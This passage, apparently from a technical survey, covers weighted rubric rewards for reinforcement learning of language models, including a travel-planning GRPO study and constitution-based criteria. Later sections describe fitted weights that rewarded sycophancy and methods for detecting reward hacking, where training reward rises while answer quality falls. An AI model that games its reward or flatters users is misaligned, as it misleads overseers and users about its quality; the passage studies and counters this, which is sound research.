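The fitted weights have the highest F1 by about one point, which is within the margin of error. They do far better on refusal style than the smaller hand-set weights, probably because those were too small to outweigh the helpfulness model. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten recovers most of the improvement in style but adds needless refusals. Much of the benefit of fitting here may therefore come from getting the overall size of the rule term right, which a designer could also try to do by testing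 several multipliers.

Most later work uses checklists with preset weights, like those of Gunjal and colleagues, rather than fitted weights. *RAR^2* (2026) describes the usual reward, which divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights so that rewards are comparable between requests with long and short checklists. It also measures how reliable each criterion is by separating stable differences between answers from noise in repeated judgements of the same answer.

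### Training on the travel score

The travel score is one of the few rewards with weights fitted to people's choices. Qu and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-14B, an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They first trained the model to imitate 2,094 plans by GPT-5.4 that had passed the gate for format and common sense. They then tried two ways of using the score, both limited to its rule-based criteria. In one, the model wrote five plans per request and learned to imitate the highest-scoring one. In the other, they applied GRPO to groups of eight plans.

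Travel experts then compared each version's plans with GPT-5.4's. The table gives GPT-5.4's win rate, counting only unanimous verdicts on pairs where both plans passed the gate.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Minimal requests | Free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.701 | 0.785 |
| Imitating GPT-5.4 | 0.549 | 0.614 |
| Imitating its own best plans | 0.504 | 0.561 |
| GRPO | 0.477 | 0.513 |

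By the end, experts chose each of the two models' plans about equally often, though Qu and colleagues note that this does not prove the models are equal.

About two thirds of the fall from 0.701 to 0.477 came from imitating GPT-5.4, before the fitted weights were used. The rest came from the combined effects of the weights, the gate and the additional training.

The gate probably influenced GRPO more than the weights did. A plan with a format fault gets −3, while a valid plan gets at least 2. Suppose seven valid plans in a group of eight have rewards spaced evenly from 2.5 to 2.8, and the eighth gets 2.65. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the scaled rewards of the best and worst plans differ by 3.2. If the eighth plan has a format fault instead, the scaled rewards of the best and worst valid plans differ by 0.16, and training makes even the worst valid plan more likely. After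 the imitation stage, about 17% of the model's plans for minimal requests failed the format check. If these failures were spread at random, 78% of groups of eight would contain at least one.

The free-form results also suggest that the exact weights mattered little. GRPO also improved the experts' verdicts on free-form plans, even though all the training requests were minimal. The rule-based criteria carry about 90% of the fitted quality weight for minimal requests but only 37% for free-form requests, where ranking the planning systems by these criteria gives an order unrelated to the full score's (Kendall's τ of −0.07).

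Isolating the effect of the weights would require repeating the training with equal weights, and Qu and colleagues don't report doing this. Their closest test is the sensitivity test discussed earlier, which involved no training. They also trained each version only once, so the results don't show how much a second run would differ.

In a later test on their travel website, users accepted 16.1% of 113,783 itineraries from the GRPO model, compared with 7.35% of 425,784 from the commercial model the site used before. The GRPO model now handles all requests. The acceptance rates are valuable evidence because they come from travellers, whereas experts supplied the judgements used to fit the weights. But the test compared two entire models, so the gain could be due to the imitation of GPT-5.4 or a lower rate of invalid plans rather than the weights.

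### Fitted weights as a starting point

Designers can adjust the fitted weights before training on them. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) use fitted weights as a baseline in this way in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document describing how its models should behave, into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in experiments. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored candidate answers on the criteria and ranked the answers with access to the constitution. A Plackett–Luce model fitted to about 800 rankings from each model gave the baseline weights. These weights therefore describe how a model applied the constitution, with no human annotators involved.

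For Gemma, the fit gave a positive weight to sycophancy, which here means changing a verdict to suit the user's opinion. The constitution explicitly discourages this. The researchers spotted the incentive in the weights and corrected it:

r′ = r − β × σ × (g_towards + g_away).

In this formula, r is the baseline reward and σ is its standard deviation over the candidate answers. The two g terms measure how far an answer shifts towards the user's opinion and how far it shifts away. Penalising only shifts towards the user's opinion might have taught the models to contradict their users. As β rose, all three models became less likely to rate the same text higher for a user who liked it than for one who disliked it. The same was true for a type of text that was not in the training data.

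Other adjustments involved a tradeoff. Raising the weights on helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful, so a designer still has to decide how much harm to accept.

The short list of criteria also blocked some bias. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels for job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Models trained with neural reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the weighted criteria changed little. The relevant criterion measures whether a recommendation depends on gender but not which gender it favours, so the weights could not directly reward stereotypes.

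These experiments put less pressure on the score than GRPO does. For each request, the program picked the highest-scoring answer from a small fixed set and the model learned to imitate it, so the model had no chance to discover new ways of earning reward. The researchers acknowledge this limit and warn that behaviours missing from the criteria could still change in unwanted ways.

### Different weights for training and evaluation

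Weights that describe what people want are not always the best ones for training a model, because the model can learn only from criteria on which its answers differ, however important the other criteria are. Suppose all eight answers in a GRPO group include a safety warning, which has a weight of 5. The warning adds the same amount to every reward, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. A criterion that none of the answers meets also has no effect.

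*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate weights for training and evaluation. Its method, POW3R, gives more training weight to criteria that currently distinguish the model's answers, but keeps the human-assigned weights for evaluation. POW3R beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons across three models and two data sets, and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. Designers could likewise adjust fitted weights for training and keep the original ones for evaluation.

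The gain in quality seems modest. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tests a rival method that predicts from each criterion's text how hard it is to meet and how sharply it separates answers. The rival method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO and 0.8 points higher than POW3R, so POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by about 0.9 points. Both studies measure success by the criteria themselves, so these gains don't show that people would like the answers better.

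### Checks during training

The most direct check is to show annotators, at regular intervals, two answers to the same held-out request, one from the current model and one from the model before training. If the reward keeps rising while the share of annotators who prefer the newer answers stalls or falls, designers should stop training. Detecting a large reversal takes few comparisons. If people preferred the original model as often as the LLM judges in the medical study did, about 33 independent comparisons would be enough under Lee's rule for sample sizes. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,050.

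LLM judges can check the model between rounds of human comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and tracks how many criteria the training judge accepts but the stronger one rejects. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to make reward and quality diverge, then tested an AI agent that looks for the start of the divergence in the training logs.

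Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the checklist provided, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are when the checklist is removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the checklist without being given it. In all four main runs, the difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores. With the weaker training judge, the training reward was still rising near the end of training, long after that peak. However, the signal can't be used to check whether the checklist has the right criteria.

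Designers should also plot each criterion separately, including those with a weight of zero, because the total can rise while accuracy falls. They should plot simple properties, such as length, and the correlations between criteria as well. In the example at the start of this section, the fall in the correlation between accuracy and completeness from 0.8 towards −0.8 would have revealed the problem before anyone collected a new judgement.

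When the correlations change, designers can refit the weights to new comparisons of the model's current answers. By then, training has produced trade-offs that were rare in the original data. In the example, the answer that improved slightly on both criteria is 5 points ahead of the padded answer on accuracy and 2 behind on completeness, so annotators who prefer it must give accuracy a weight above 2/7, or about 0.29. A few consistent choices like this would rule out the fitted weight of 0.1. If new pairs are scarce, a penalty on the distance from the old weights prevents large random changes in the other weights.

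*MetaRubric* (2026) also revises weights between stages of training, but it shifts them towards the groups of criteria that the model fails most often. This directs training at the model's weak points without using new evidence about what people prefer. Refitting the weights to human choices can't make up for a missing criterion, so if annotators keep rejecting answers that score well on every existing one, the list needs a new criterion.
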